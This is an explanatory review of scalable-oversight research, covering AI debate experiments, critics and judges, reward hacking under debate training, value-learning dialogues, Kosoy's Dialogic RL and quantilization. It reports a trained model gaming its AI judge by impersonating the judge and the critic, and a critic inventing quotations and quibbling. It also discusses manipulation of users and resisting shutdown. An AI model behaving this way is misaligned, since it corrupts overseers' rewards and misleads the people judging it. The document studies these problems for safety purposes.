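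In those four cases, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. An earlier test, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), also found that the number of turns made no significant difference. These results fit poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on a long exchange to lead the judge to one decisive step. The problems may have been too simple to need a long exchange, since there is little left to argue about once a critic names an input on which a program fails.

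In the May study, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it. In a sample of its correct verdicts on code, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution itself 67–82% of the time when there was no critic, but only 16–31% when there was one. Judges that benefited from debate also relied heavily on the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judging is rubber-stamping.

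A commenter on the online report objected that this is not really debate, because a critic who is free to agree is closer to a grader's assistant than to an opponent, and the researchers accepted this. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favors debate over consultancy. The researchers rescored the results by averaging the judge's accuracy on correct solutions with its accuracy on incorrect ones, and debate still led consultancy by 6 to 14 percentage points in the five successful cases. The objection about the critic's role matters more for training, because a critic rewarded for winning might learn to exploit a judge that trusts it.

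### Letting debaters concede

If weak judges have trouble choosing between two opponents, the opponents could try to settle the question themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrowed this idea from human mediation in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two AIs start with different answers to an expert-level multiple-choice question. In each of up to five turns, they look for the crux, meaning the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each AI then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. In the comparison debate, neither AI could switch answers.

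The researchers used 620 questions on which exactly one of the two AIs had been right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker than the AIs they judged.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads separate arguments from both AIs | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the first answer of the stronger AI in each pair | 64.6% |

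Standard debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers at random. Disagreement resolution did much better, but the judge contributed little. The AIs ended up agreeing at least 96% of the time, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% result therefore mostly measures how well two AIs can work out which of them is right. A judge that accepts nearly every agreement would also accept a lie that both AIs had agreed on. Jiang and colleagues assume that the AIs are honest, and warn that even honest ones can persuade each other of a wrong answer.

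The benefit also depended on which AIs took part. GPT-4o gave up its current answer in 86% of its moves, and in 36% it swapped a correct answer for a wrong one. When it was paired with Claude Sonnet 4, disagreement resolution averaged 56.5%, compared with 59.3% when the judge read separate arguments from both. With stronger judges, debate scored about three points higher than disagreement resolution. Similarly, in the AI half of Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, making three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

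Honest AIs should probably have the chance to concede. But this experiment does not test the case where people most need scalable oversight, when they can't assume an AI is honest.

### Training debaters to win

The debaters in these experiments had no training in debate. Training could make them more truthful or just better at fooling the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared these effects in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means getting a higher reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

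One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticized her solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In the baseline, the judge voted on Alice's solution without hearing from Bob. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

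When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to cheat. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. When she trained with Bob, she did not develop these tricks, and her accuracy stayed close to its peak.

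That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers trained Alice on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small. The stability is more useful, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and need a method that still works if they train for too long.

Bob was harder to control than Alice. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Limiting him to 150 words fixed this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

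Rewards also overrode instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions won more often. This is encouraging, but an instruction is probably much easier to unlearn than a goal acquired in earlier training. The pressure to win also made Bob less honest. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely conceded and often quibbled over the wording of the problem.

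Bob invented quotations when the judge could not reason at length. Giving Alice a chance to reply made this judge more reliable, so rebuttals may help more in training than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side it favored. He made slow progress even though he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so getting a weak judge to accept the truth evidently takes a different skill from knowing it.

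### Questions without an answer key

Every accuracy figure so far comes from questions with known answers, such as logic puzzles, exam questions, mathematics problems, and questions about scientific facts or programs, so none measures whether debate improves judgments about values. In 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* raised the question of whether debate's central assumption holds "outside domains of easily fact-checkable statements", and nobody has settled it.

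One experiment did use moral dilemmas and contested opinions. For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues first asked four AIs for their views on 145 such questions. They then described the judge to each AI as someone likely to disagree with it, and let it choose which side to defend. For example, they told an AI that put duty before retribution that the judge was vindictive and favored vigilante justice. The AIs frequently switched to the side this imaginary judge would prefer, but did so much less often when the researchers gave no description.

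The actual judge was another AI, instructed to be objective. It chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of debates, regardless of who was arguing. The questions have no correct answers to compare its verdicts with, so nobody can tell whether it recognized the better case each time or made up its mind before reading the arguments.

The AIs were also more persuasive when they argued for their own views. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is weak for questions about values, because an AI's opinion about a moral dilemma may be mistaken, and arguing sincerely would then make the mistake more persuasive.

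The results about facts may not carry over to questions of value. In the coding and logic experiments, the critic helped by pointing to something the judge could check, such as an input that breaks a program. The judge has no comparable way to check whether loyalty matters more than fairness. Flattery is also harder to expose when no fact can refute it, so the best way to win may be to agree with the judge's moral views. Kenton and colleagues likewise expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from flattering ones on subjective questions.

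Even measuring success is difficult. A researcher can look up whether someone who changed their mind about aircraft is now right. But if someone changes their mind about euthanasia, the researcher can't tell from their before-and-after answers whether the change came from careful thought or from pressure.

### A reward model for one person

If the aim is to learn what one person values, researchers can check whether an AI predicts judgments that the person makes separately, without needing answers that are correct for everyone. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) takes this approach. Its system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, uses a conversation to build a reward model for a single user. The system is meant to help with the problem that debate handles worst, which is that people may not have a settled preference to report.

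The user starts by naming a value, such as respect. The system groups similar recordings of an agent's behavior, shows the user a typical example from each group, and asks whether the behavior is respectful and why. A language model then guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others they might consider. The user explains why these features do or don't matter, and can revise their earlier answers if their idea of respect has changed.

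Next, the system looks for a case it can't predict. For each new trajectory τ, the language model gives one probability that the user would call it respectful and another that they would call it disrespectful. Its uncertainty is

$$U(\tau) = 1 - |p(\text{respectful}) - p(\text{disrespectful})|$$

The uncertainty is 0.9 if the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.1 if they are 0.95 and 0.05. The system asks the user about the case with the highest uncertainty and adds the answer to the conversation. The finished reward model is a language model that reads the whole conversation before it classifies a new trajectory.

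The researchers ran two studies with students and others recruited at the University of Waterloo. In the first, 21 people judged whether an agent behaved respectfully on a small farm where four agents each owned an orchard. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option might harm someone. Each participant talked with the system and then labeled 50 scenarios. The researchers tested the reward models on 20 scenarios not used to build them. The main baseline also used a language model and the participant's explanations of examples, but left out the reflective conversation. The researchers also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labels per person.

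| Method | Respectful farming (21 people) | Self-driving car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Same approach without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The farming figures average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful behavior, so guessing would score 50%. Reflection improved the language model's predictions in both studies, but the second had only nine people, so its gain of 12 points is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27.

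In the farming study, people meant different things by respect. Some cared whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, others whether it picked up garbage before apples, and only one pair of participants used the same criteria. A model trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing. This is a strong argument against averaging everyone's feedback into one reward model, at least for a concept as open as respect. People agreed more about the car, and ordinary neural networks performed best by a wide margin on that task.

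Blair and colleagues emphasize that their method needs few examples, four in the farming study and six in the car study, but it doesn't save the user time. The conversation about the car averaged about 18 minutes. At the speed participants worked, labeling 30 scenarios would have taken about seven minutes, and a neural network trained on those labels was 14 points more accurate. The conversation seems worthwhile mainly when people disagree and their reasons are hard to infer from labels alone. The system also ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model now, and a current model might use the same conversation much better.

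A harder problem is that the conversation can change the values it is supposed to measure. Seven of the 21 farming participants revised their answers, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Because participants labeled the test scenarios afterwards, some of the system's advantage may come from predicting a definition it had helped to shape. An accuracy score can't show whether the system helped participants understand their own values or influenced them. The study also tested only how well the system predicted labels, so it doesn't show how an AI trained on one of these reward models would behave.

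### Joint inquiry instead of persuasion

The system in the farming study made suggestions to help users think rather than to win an argument. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) argue in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* that conversations about values should generally work this way. Most formal research on argument between AI systems concerns persuasion, where one side wins, but Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want researchers to concentrate on inquiry, where the participants reason together towards a decision.

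In a persuasion dialogue, each side builds its own arguments and has no reason to attack them. In an inquiry, the person and the AI can each supply half of an argument, and either can point out a flaw in something they said themselves. The AI's job is to help the person explore the possible positions, including ones they hadn't considered, without steering them towards a particular one.

Their simplest example is a travel assistant that offers beach holidays in Dubai and Miami. The user picks Miami. When the assistant asks why, the user says that, according to Amnesty International, Dubai has unethical labor practices. The assistant learns that the user cares about ethical labor practices and can apply this to later decisions. It would have missed this value if it had recorded only the choice.

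Formal rules determine which claims stand. An argument that attacks another defeats it unless the attacked argument ranks higher. Suppose a user wants to ban abortion because all humans have a right to life, and the AI raises a woman's right to choose. If the user ranks the right to life higher, the proposal stands until the AI asks why. It then fails until the user gives a reason for the ranking. If the user also supports the death penalty, the AI can point out the conflict. The user might then refine the principle to exclude people who have killed someone.

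Ideally, a dialogue of this kind would be sound and complete, meaning that it establishes a claim exactly when the claim follows from the participants' combined beliefs under the rules. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe existing systems that meet this standard for simpler dialogues, but nobody had yet extended the proofs to joint inquiry about preferences and values. They also found that language models could recognize common types of argument but struggled to tell similar types apart. They proposed a research program and did not test whether such conversations help people or make an AI's picture of those people's values more accurate.

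Inquiry suits questions of value better than a contest does, because people can give reasons, notice contradictions and change their minds without anyone losing. But its formal guarantees assume that every participant is honest and raises every relevant point. Debate includes an opponent because an AI might be dishonest or leave points out. Even a well-meaning AI can start persuading people instead of inquiring with them. In the abortion example, when the conversation turns to consequences, the AI cites studies showing that giving women the right to choose reduces poverty in developing countries, but offers no evidence for the other side.

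## Dialogic Reinforcement Learning: an AI that questions its user

Vanessa Kosoy designed Dialogic Reinforcement Learning (Dialogic RL) for conversations in which the AI might manipulate its user, on purpose or not. The AI asks about the user's values and beliefs in questions that have exact mathematical meanings, and it has to account for the risk that asking them will do harm. Kosoy presented the scheme in August 2020 at one of the online *AI Safety Discussion Days*. In the abstract of her talk, she called it a "draft proposal for an end-to-end solution" to making AI act on human values. It is a theoretical design, and no one has yet proved that the whole of it works.

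### The goal: low subjective regret

Subjective regret compares an AI with the policy that would be best if the user's own values and beliefs were correct, instead of the best policy for the world as it really is. Write μ for the user's beliefs about how the world works and what is valuable in it, and U for the return. The subjective regret of a policy π is then

$$R(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[U \mid \pi'] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[U \mid \pi]$$

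At the start the AI doesn't know μ, and learning it takes time. Kosoy therefore asks that subjective regret shrink toward zero as the AI gives more weight to the distant future. Suppose each reward counts γ times as much as a reward one step earlier, with γ just below 1. An AI that spends 20 steps asking questions, earns nothing during them and then acts perfectly forever loses a share 1 − γ²⁰ of the best possible return. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999, which gives the distant future more weight, reduces that loss from about 18% to 0.2%.

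The calculation assumes that the AI can make up for lost time. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes explains why most proofs of this kind fail if there are traps, meaning irreversibly bad actions. A learner that tries everything to find out what works will eventually try the trap. Kosoy gives a minimal example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). In one possible world, action A leads permanently to a bad state and action B to a good one. In another, the reverse is true. Experimenting doesn't help, because the first action the AI tries has a permanent result. But the user may know which world this is, in which case the AI can find out by asking a single question.

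### Why the AI should use the user's beliefs

In *Policy Alignment* (2018), Abram Demski argues that an AI should not learn only its user's values and rely on its own beliefs about how to satisfy them, even if it knows more than the user. In one of his examples, an AI and the people it serves disagree about a plan because they started from very different assumptions. The AI expects the plan to do a lot of good by human standards, the people expect it to do a lot of harm, and there is no time to test who is right. An AI that combines human values with its own beliefs will carry out the plan, while one that also uses human beliefs will not.

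The AI may be right, but people have no way to tell an AI with better beliefs from an overconfident one. Demski points out that even if an AI's beliefs happened to match reality perfectly, people would have no reason to trust it unless it could explain itself.

A commenter objected that if an AI knows the winning lottery numbers but can't explain how, it should still buy the ticket, even though its user would think the ticket a waste of money. Demski replied that the user also has beliefs about the AI. By the user's estimate, a $2 ticket with a one in ten million chance of winning $1 million is worth ten cents. But if the user thinks the AI has even a 1% chance of being right when it is sure of the numbers, the ticket is worth $10,000 when the AI is sure, and the user's own beliefs favor buying it. If the user thinks the AI is deluded about lotteries, they have good reason not to want it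 buying tickets.

Demski gives the same kind of answer to the complaint that human beliefs are poor. If a user trusts some algorithm more than their own judgment, an AI that acts on the user's beliefs will run the algorithm and use its output. The AI also keeps learning, because the user has beliefs about what each new observation would mean. How well this works depends on whether the user trusts the right algorithms, and Demski concedes that people may trust the wrong ones.

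Keeping beliefs and values together also has a mathematical justification. As Demski recounts, Jeffrey and Bolker showed that a person's choices can't fully separate how likely they think an event is from how much they care about it. Suppose a homeowner thinks a flood has a 1% chance of happening and would cost them 1,000 points, an expected loss of 10. An AI that watches them buy insurance might conclude that they see a 10% chance of losing 100 points, which also comes to 10. If the AI then substitutes its own probability estimate of 5%, it calculates an expected loss of 5, when the homeowner's actual values would give 50, and it protects the house far too little. Dialogic RL asks the user about probabilities directly, which may make beliefs and values easier to separate. It also uses the two together, so a mistake in separating them does less damage.

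In the comments, Wei Dai raised the problem that people who are deeply confused about what to believe may not want an AI to adopt their current probabilities uncritically. Demski answered that such people also expect good arguments to change their minds, so an AI acting on their beliefs would take those arguments into account and might search for more. But another commenter worried that an AI that can change a user's mind by explaining its plans can also manipulate what it is supposed to obey. Dialogic RL needs some way to distinguish explanation from manipulation, so Kosoy makes manipulation one of the things the AI reasons about.

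### A formal language and a model of the world

The AI asks its questions in a formal language, F, in which every statement has one exact meaning. These statements are about M, a model of the world from the AI's point of view. M covers what the AI can observe and do, how the world responds, what the user values, and corruption, which is any process that manipulates the user or makes their answers unreliable. Examples of corruption include flattery and a stranger typing on the user's keyboard.

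Kosoy leaves open how M should represent values. The simplest choice is a reward the AI can observe, but people care about many things they never see. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to save someone in Africa from malaria. She usually doesn't see the result. With a suitable version of M, the AI could ask how much Alice values the life saved without needing a signal that she had saved it. Other versions allow for values that change over time, or for a user too unsure to give a single probability.

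M also contains the conversation, including how the user answers. The AI could therefore ask how reliable the user expects their own answers to be late at night or after reading a long argument, a question that has no equivalent in a reward model.

Each question asks for the probability of some statement in F or the expected value of some quantity. Subjective regret depends only on these numbers, so the AI can use the answers directly. If it received a rating of four out of five instead, it would have to guess what the evaluator thought they were rating. The drawback is that the questions are long. To ask about a child in a living room, the AI has to define "child" and "living room" in terms that it can compute, and no user could be expected to understand the resulting question.

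### Annotations and refutations

The AI therefore attaches an annotation to each formal question, in which it explains the question in ordinary language and tries to convince the user that the explanation is accurate. The user accepts, rejects or grades the annotation, and answers the question only if the annotation is correct and they can answer. Without this step, an honest answer to a mistranslated question would give the AI a false belief about the user that neither of them would notice.

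But a user who can't read the formula has little basis for judging whether the annotation is accurate. Kosoy suggests that the AI should write a second text in which it tries to refute the annotation, as an opponent would in a debate. The debate is only about whether the annotation translates the formula accurately, which is a much narrower question than what the user should want.

An AI that searched for the single most effective question might find one that manipulates the user. To reduce this risk, Kosoy proposes quantilization, which means choosing at random among the best fraction of options from a trusted distribution.

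### One exchange from start to finish

The household robot mentioned earlier left scissors within reach of visiting children because its owner assumed it knew the children were coming. With Dialogic RL, the robot could have asked its owner whether any children would be visiting.

Suppose it is noon, and the robot must either leave the scissors on a low table, where the owner likes to have them, or lock them in a drawer. The robot knows from earlier answers that having the scissors handy is worth 1 point to the owner, and that leaving them near a child for an afternoon has an expected cost of 10 points. If p is the probability that a child will be in the room, leaving the scissors out is worth 1 − 10p. Locking them away is worth 0, so the robot should leave them out only if p is below 10%. Its formal question is

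$$P\big(\exists x\, \exists t \in [14, 18]:\ \text{Child}(x) \land \text{InLivingRoom}(x, t)\big) = \ ?$$

The first annotation is a question about how likely it is that a child who lives in the house will be in the living room between two and six o'clock. The owner has no children and is ready to answer 0%. But according to the accompanying refutation, the formula covers every child, including visitors. If the owner's niece came over, the formula would be true even though the answer to the annotation would still be no.

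The owner rejects the annotation. The robot writes another, asking how likely it is that any child, resident or visitor, will be in the living room at any time between two and six. The only objection in the new refutation is that a tall 15-year-old might not count as a child, which the owner considers unimportant. They accept the annotation and answer 90%, because their sister is bringing her children at three. Leaving the scissors out is now worth 1 − 9 = −8 points, so the robot locks them away.

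If the owner had answered the first annotation, the robot would have taken p to be 0 and left the scissors out. This choice is 8 points worse than the best one under the owner's real beliefs, so the robot's subjective regret would have been 8. A careless translation, with no intent to mislead, would have led to the same regret, and the refutation would have exposed it just as well.

Low subjective regret protects the owner from the robot's misunderstandings, but not from the owner's own mistakes. If the owner had forgotten about the visit and answered 1%, leaving the scissors out would have been the right choice by their beliefs, with no subjective regret. The robot could still react once it saw the children at the door, because the owner would surely agree that this changes the probability.

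Another weakness is that the owner has to trust the robot's claim, in its refutation, that the formula includes visiting nieces. Because F has exact rules, a simple, trusted program could check this by evaluating the formula for a case with one visiting child, but harder questions may not have such a test case. The AI also needs an incentive to refute its own annotations. Debaters have one because the game is zero-sum, but an AI that gained only from getting its annotations accepted would have a strong incentive to write weak refutations.

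### Building a shared vocabulary

The robot could not ask its question until it and the owner had agreed what "child" meant. Kosoy expects an AI and its user to build up a shared language over time. The AI defines a concept in F and explains it in ordinary words. Once the user understands it, both can use it to define more complicated concepts. For example, "safe for children" might be defined using "child" and "sharp", and "ready for visitors" using "safe for children". Each question can then be short, even if writing it out in full would take thousands of pages.

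Some concepts are easier to convey by example. The owner could pick out the children in a set of photographs and let the robot infer a rule for recognizing them. Kosoy would allow this only if the robot chose its rule from a fairly restricted family that could not contain a subagent, meaning a program with aims of its own. Such a program might label every photograph correctly during training and misuse the concept later.

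The user is more likely to find an error when agreeing on small definitions one at a time than when answering a single enormous question. But a mistake in an early definition affects everything that depends on it. If a concept rests on 50 others, and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is about 61%. The user is also unlikely to recheck a word once they think they know what it means.

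Kosoy sees a strong connection between annotations and transparency research, the effort to explain what goes on inside AI systems. A robot's concept of a living room is probably close enough to its owner's for a short explanation to work. A more capable AI may rely on concepts that nobody has a word for, and explaining those in ordinary language could be as hard as making the AI transparent.

### When the user asks the questions

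The user can also question the AI, which is supposed to keep them informed about its strategy and help them give better answers. The user asks in ordinary language. The AI translates the question into F and presents the translation with one text that defends it and another that attacks it, again using quantilization to choose what to present. If the user rejects the translation, they can tell the AI to try again. If they accept it, the AI answers as well as it can.

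For instance, an owner going away for a week might ask what the robot will do with their belongings. The robot translates this as a question about which objects will be in a different place when the owner returns. The owner then reads in the attacking text that the answer would leave out any object the robot throws away, because that object would no longer be in any place. The owner rejects the translation and so isn't misled by the answer.

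Some questions are hard to answer even with a perfect translation. If the owner asks for a guarantee that the robot will never open the safe, the robot may have to construct a formal proof about its own behavior, and it may fail.

Other answers could be dangerous. Kosoy imagines a user who asks about a possible future and gets a detailed description containing something that could manipulate them, such as very effective propaganda from that future. One solution is to allow only short answers. Another is to design the AI's prior so that the AI recognizes the danger and either refuses to answer or censors part of the answer, and tells the user it has done so. Short answers seem safer to start with because a length limit doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. An AI that decides what its user may safely know has a lot of influence over the user's beliefs, which Dialogic RL relies on to constrain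 the AI.

### The baseline policy and committed answers

The AI has to act in the world while it is still learning, and its actions could do damage directly. It therefore starts with a baseline policy that is supposed to be fairly safe, such as doing nothing or imitating a person. It departs from this baseline only as it learns from its earlier questions and actions what else is safe. To be useful as well as safe, it has to find the best mix of asking questions and trying things out.

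How safe a baseline is depends on the job. Doing nothing is usually safe for a household robot, but not for a self-driving car on a motorway. Imitating a competent driver would work better there, though the car would also copy the driver's mistakes.

Users need time to think about important decisions, but waiting too long can be harmful. Kosoy's commitment mechanism is meant to give them as much time as the situation allows. The AI waits to ask for a committed answer until shortly before it must take an irreversible step that depends on the answer. It also shows the user the Pareto frontier, the set of options that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another.

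Suppose the household robot is clearing an attic that contains a box of old letters, and the recycling truck comes on Friday. The owner has not decided whether they care more about the letters or the space. The robot can start on everything else on Monday. On Friday morning, it asks the owner for a firm decision and shows, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much each plan would be worth to them under either decision.

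| Plan | If the letters matter more | If the space matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Recycle the letters | 0 | 10 |
| Scan the letters, then recycle them | 7 | 8 |
| Keep the letters | 10 | 2 |
| Rent a storage unit | 6 | 5 |

Whatever the owner decides, renting a storage unit is worse than scanning, so only the other three plans are on the frontier. The owner may notice that scanning is a good choice either way and that they don't have to settle the question.

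The owner can still change their mind after committing. The AI then can't guarantee the best outcome, but it should recover as well as it can, for example by asking relatives for copies of letters it has already recycled. Game theorists call a plan subgame perfect if it remains the best one from every situation that could arise, including those that follow a mistake.

The mechanism depends on the AI recognizing an irreversible step before it takes one. This is easy with a recycling truck but harder when the harm builds up gradually. An owner might forget how to cook because the robot always does it, though no single meal makes the loss irreversible. An AI that handles many tasks for a user might also ask for many committed answers just before the deadlines, when the user is least able to think them over. In later work on users whose beliefs change, Kosoy dropped the separate mechanism and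 let the AI decide when to wait based on the user's own view of how much their beliefs will improve.

### What the scheme requires of the user

Kosoy wants to assume as little as possible about the user's competence, so the scheme allows for a user who refuses to answer, contradicts themselves or changes their mind. It has a response to each, but some are more convincing than others.

Kosoy suggests two ways to handle questions that users refuse to answer. One is to assume that the questions they can answer are enough. The other is to compare the AI with a policy that knows every answer the user could give, rather than one that knows everything the user believes and values. This weaker standard is easier to meet but less valuable. If a farmer can't say how much the family farm means to them, the best policy based on their other answers may be to sell it. An AI that sold it would have no regret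 by this standard, even if the farmer was heartbroken.

If a user's answers contradict each other, the AI explains the contradiction and asks the user to resolve it. For example, someone might give a 30% probability that it will rain tomorrow and a 40% probability that it will rain and be windy. These can't both be right, because every rainy and windy day is a rainy day. The user could raise the first number or lower the second, and their choice may depend on how the AI explains the problem. This hardly matters for a question about the weather, but when two moral views contradict each other, it gives the AI considerable power to push the user in one direction.

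When the user changes their mind, the AI treats the later answer as correct. This is reasonable if they have since learned something, but not if they were tired or under pressure. As with the revised answers in Blair and colleagues' farming study, it may be impossible to tell whether someone has come to understand their own values better. Dialogic RL can at least represent the possibility that the conversation corrupted the user.

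The scheme also needs users who can judge annotations, which may be its most demanding assumption. If a user did as badly with 100 misleading annotations as Carro and colleagues' participants did after an ordinary debate, the user would accept about 42 of them, and the AI would treat each resulting answer as knowledge about the user. Comparing a text with a concrete counterexample is probably easier than judging a claim about an obscure technology, so the user might accept far fewer. The study of false trust in AI explanations is also mildly encouraging, since an annotation and its refutation would show the user both sides. But neither study tested whether people can recognize a faithful translation of something they can't read.

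Finally, nobody has time to answer every question that might matter. Kosoy would let the AI predict some answers instead of asking. This assumes that the user's beliefs follow patterns, but some such assumption seems unavoidable. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* studies how much communication a group of people and AIs needs to reach approximate agreement on a list of objectives. Nayebi proves that once the group or the list is large enough, no amount of computing power or rationality lets them avoid this communication. A more intelligent AI therefore can't always make up for having asked too little, though the result doesn't rule out Dialogic RL, which has only one user and doesn't need agreement about everything.

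### Does the user's knowledge limit the AI?

Kosoy argues that an AI that has to act on its user's beliefs can still understand the world better than the user does, because a person's beliefs can refer to calculations that they could never do themselves. For example, a user might forget the code to a safe but remember that it is the smaller of the two prime factors of 829,348,951. They can't work it out in their head, but the AI can quickly calculate that the code is 7,919. When it enters that number, it is acting on the user's beliefs, even though the number never occurred to them. An engineer who trusts the equations for air flow but can't solve them for a new wing is in a similar position.

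Kosoy develops this idea in a framework called Turing reinforcement learning, in which the AI can use a general-purpose computer and learns facts by running calculations on it as well as by observing the world. When it has spare time, it can discover that a simple but hard-to-use description, such as the rule for the safe's code, is equivalent to one it can act on immediately.

This removes much of the limit but not all of it. More calculation can't help with something the user has ruled out completely, because under the standard rule for updating probabilities, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the AI observes. A user may also lack the concepts to hold any belief about a subject. People in 1800 had no concept of a virus, but they might have trusted the experimental method, and an AI acting on their beliefs could have used it to discover viruses. How capable the AI can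 be therefore depends on how much its user is willing to trust methods they don't fully understand, though greater trust also exposes the user to more harm if one of those methods is wrong.

### Too many parts

One reader objected that the design has too many parts, and suggested looking for a proof that they all follow from a single, simpler question. Kosoy was not sure this was possible, because aligning an AI involves many aspects of the world, and reducing them to a few natural assumptions might take a theory that explained human civilization and how it evolved. But she argued that the parts are not arbitrary, because most correspond to an assumption about the user.

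| Assumption | Part of the design |
|---|---|
| The user is an agent that communicates through language | Learning through dialogue |
| A small fraction of possible messages can manipulate the user | Quantilization, refutations and censored answers |
| The user has limited access to their own beliefs and values | Handling of contradictory answers, and committed answers |
| Nobody knows in advance how the user's language corresponds to F | Annotations and the shared vocabulary |
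| The world is not entirely safe | The baseline policy, and quantilization again |

Kosoy even thinks it plausible that only agents with language have values definite enough for an AI to apply in situations those agents have never faced, which would make dialogue more than a convenient way to learn values.

The table shows that each part of the design has a purpose, which is a good answer to the charge that the design is arbitrary. It is a weaker answer to the practical worry that the parts depend on one another, because it doesn't show that they are safe in combination. For instance, a censored reply can leave the user with a false belief, and that belief can lead them to accept a bad annotation, which then becomes part of the vocabulary for later questions.

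A regret bound, a proven upper limit on regret, would address this because it would apply to the whole system. It could also rule out specific dangers indirectly. If resisting shutdown would lead to a bad outcome by the user's standards, an AI with low enough subjective regret will not resist. Byrnes finds this kind of argument suspiciously easy. He believes an AI able to invent important new concepts would need something like goals to guide its thinking, and that any proof about such an AI would have to deal with those goals directly. The objection has some force against Dialogic RL, since its AI has to invent concepts and teach them to the user. Kosoy replied that any learning algorithm worth using must have regret that vanishes in the long run for some natural prior, and that today's deep learning systems do too, although nobody has yet described the right prior for them. Even if she is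 right, an AI whose regret eventually vanishes could do serious harm before then.

As a first step towards a proof, Kosoy has posed a much simpler problem. An AI has a set of possible actions, a set of possible questions with annotations, and a list of hypotheses about the user's beliefs, one of which is correct. In each round it either acts, which earns a reward and ends the game, or asks a question. The question may produce a number that the AI can learn from, produce nothing, or, if it is harmful, end the game with a reward of zero. The task is to find conditions under which the AI can do almost as well as if it had known the user's beliefs from the start, while asking only a few questions.

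The number of questions an AI needs can determine whether it should ask any. Suppose the AI can expect a reward of 0.5 if it acts immediately and 0.9 once it knows the user's beliefs, and that each question has a 1% chance of ending the game with no reward. If the AI needs three questions, its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.99³, or about 0.87. If it needs 100, the expected reward falls to about 0.33, and it would do better to act immediately. This example leaves out most of what makes Dialogic RL difficult, including the growing vocabulary and users who change their minds.

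Kosoy's later work, described in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, takes a different approach to learning a user's values and acting on them, which she calls Physicalist Superimitation. In *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, she writes that this method or something like it may make a full superintelligence easier to align than an AI that is superhuman only in a few narrow fields.

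## Keeping questions and arguments from manipulating the user

In Dialogic RL, an AI that searches for the most effective question may end up manipulating its user. A debater that searches for the statement most likely to win over a judge poses the same risk. Developers can't simply forbid manipulation if they can't list all the ways to do it.

### Choosing at random from the best options

Kosoy's main safeguard is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015. It starts from a trusted distribution, such as the questions a well-meaning person might ask and the probability of each. The AI ranks these questions by how useful it expects them to be, keeps the best ones up to a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of those at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the AI's behavior as a compromise between a human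 and a maximizer. With q at 100%, the AI imitates the person, and as q approaches zero, it picks the highest-ranked question.

This limits how likely any harmful option can become. Write D(a) for the probability of option a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability after quantilization. The options the AI keeps have a total probability of q under D, so dividing each by q makes them add up to 1 again. The options it discards drop to zero. Q(a) is therefore never more than D(a)/q, and Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that this still holds when an option straddles the cutoff. If H is the set of harmful options and p is their total probability under D, then

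$$Q(H) = \sum_{a \in H} Q(a) \le \sum_{a \in H} \frac{D(a)}{q} = \frac{p}{q}$$

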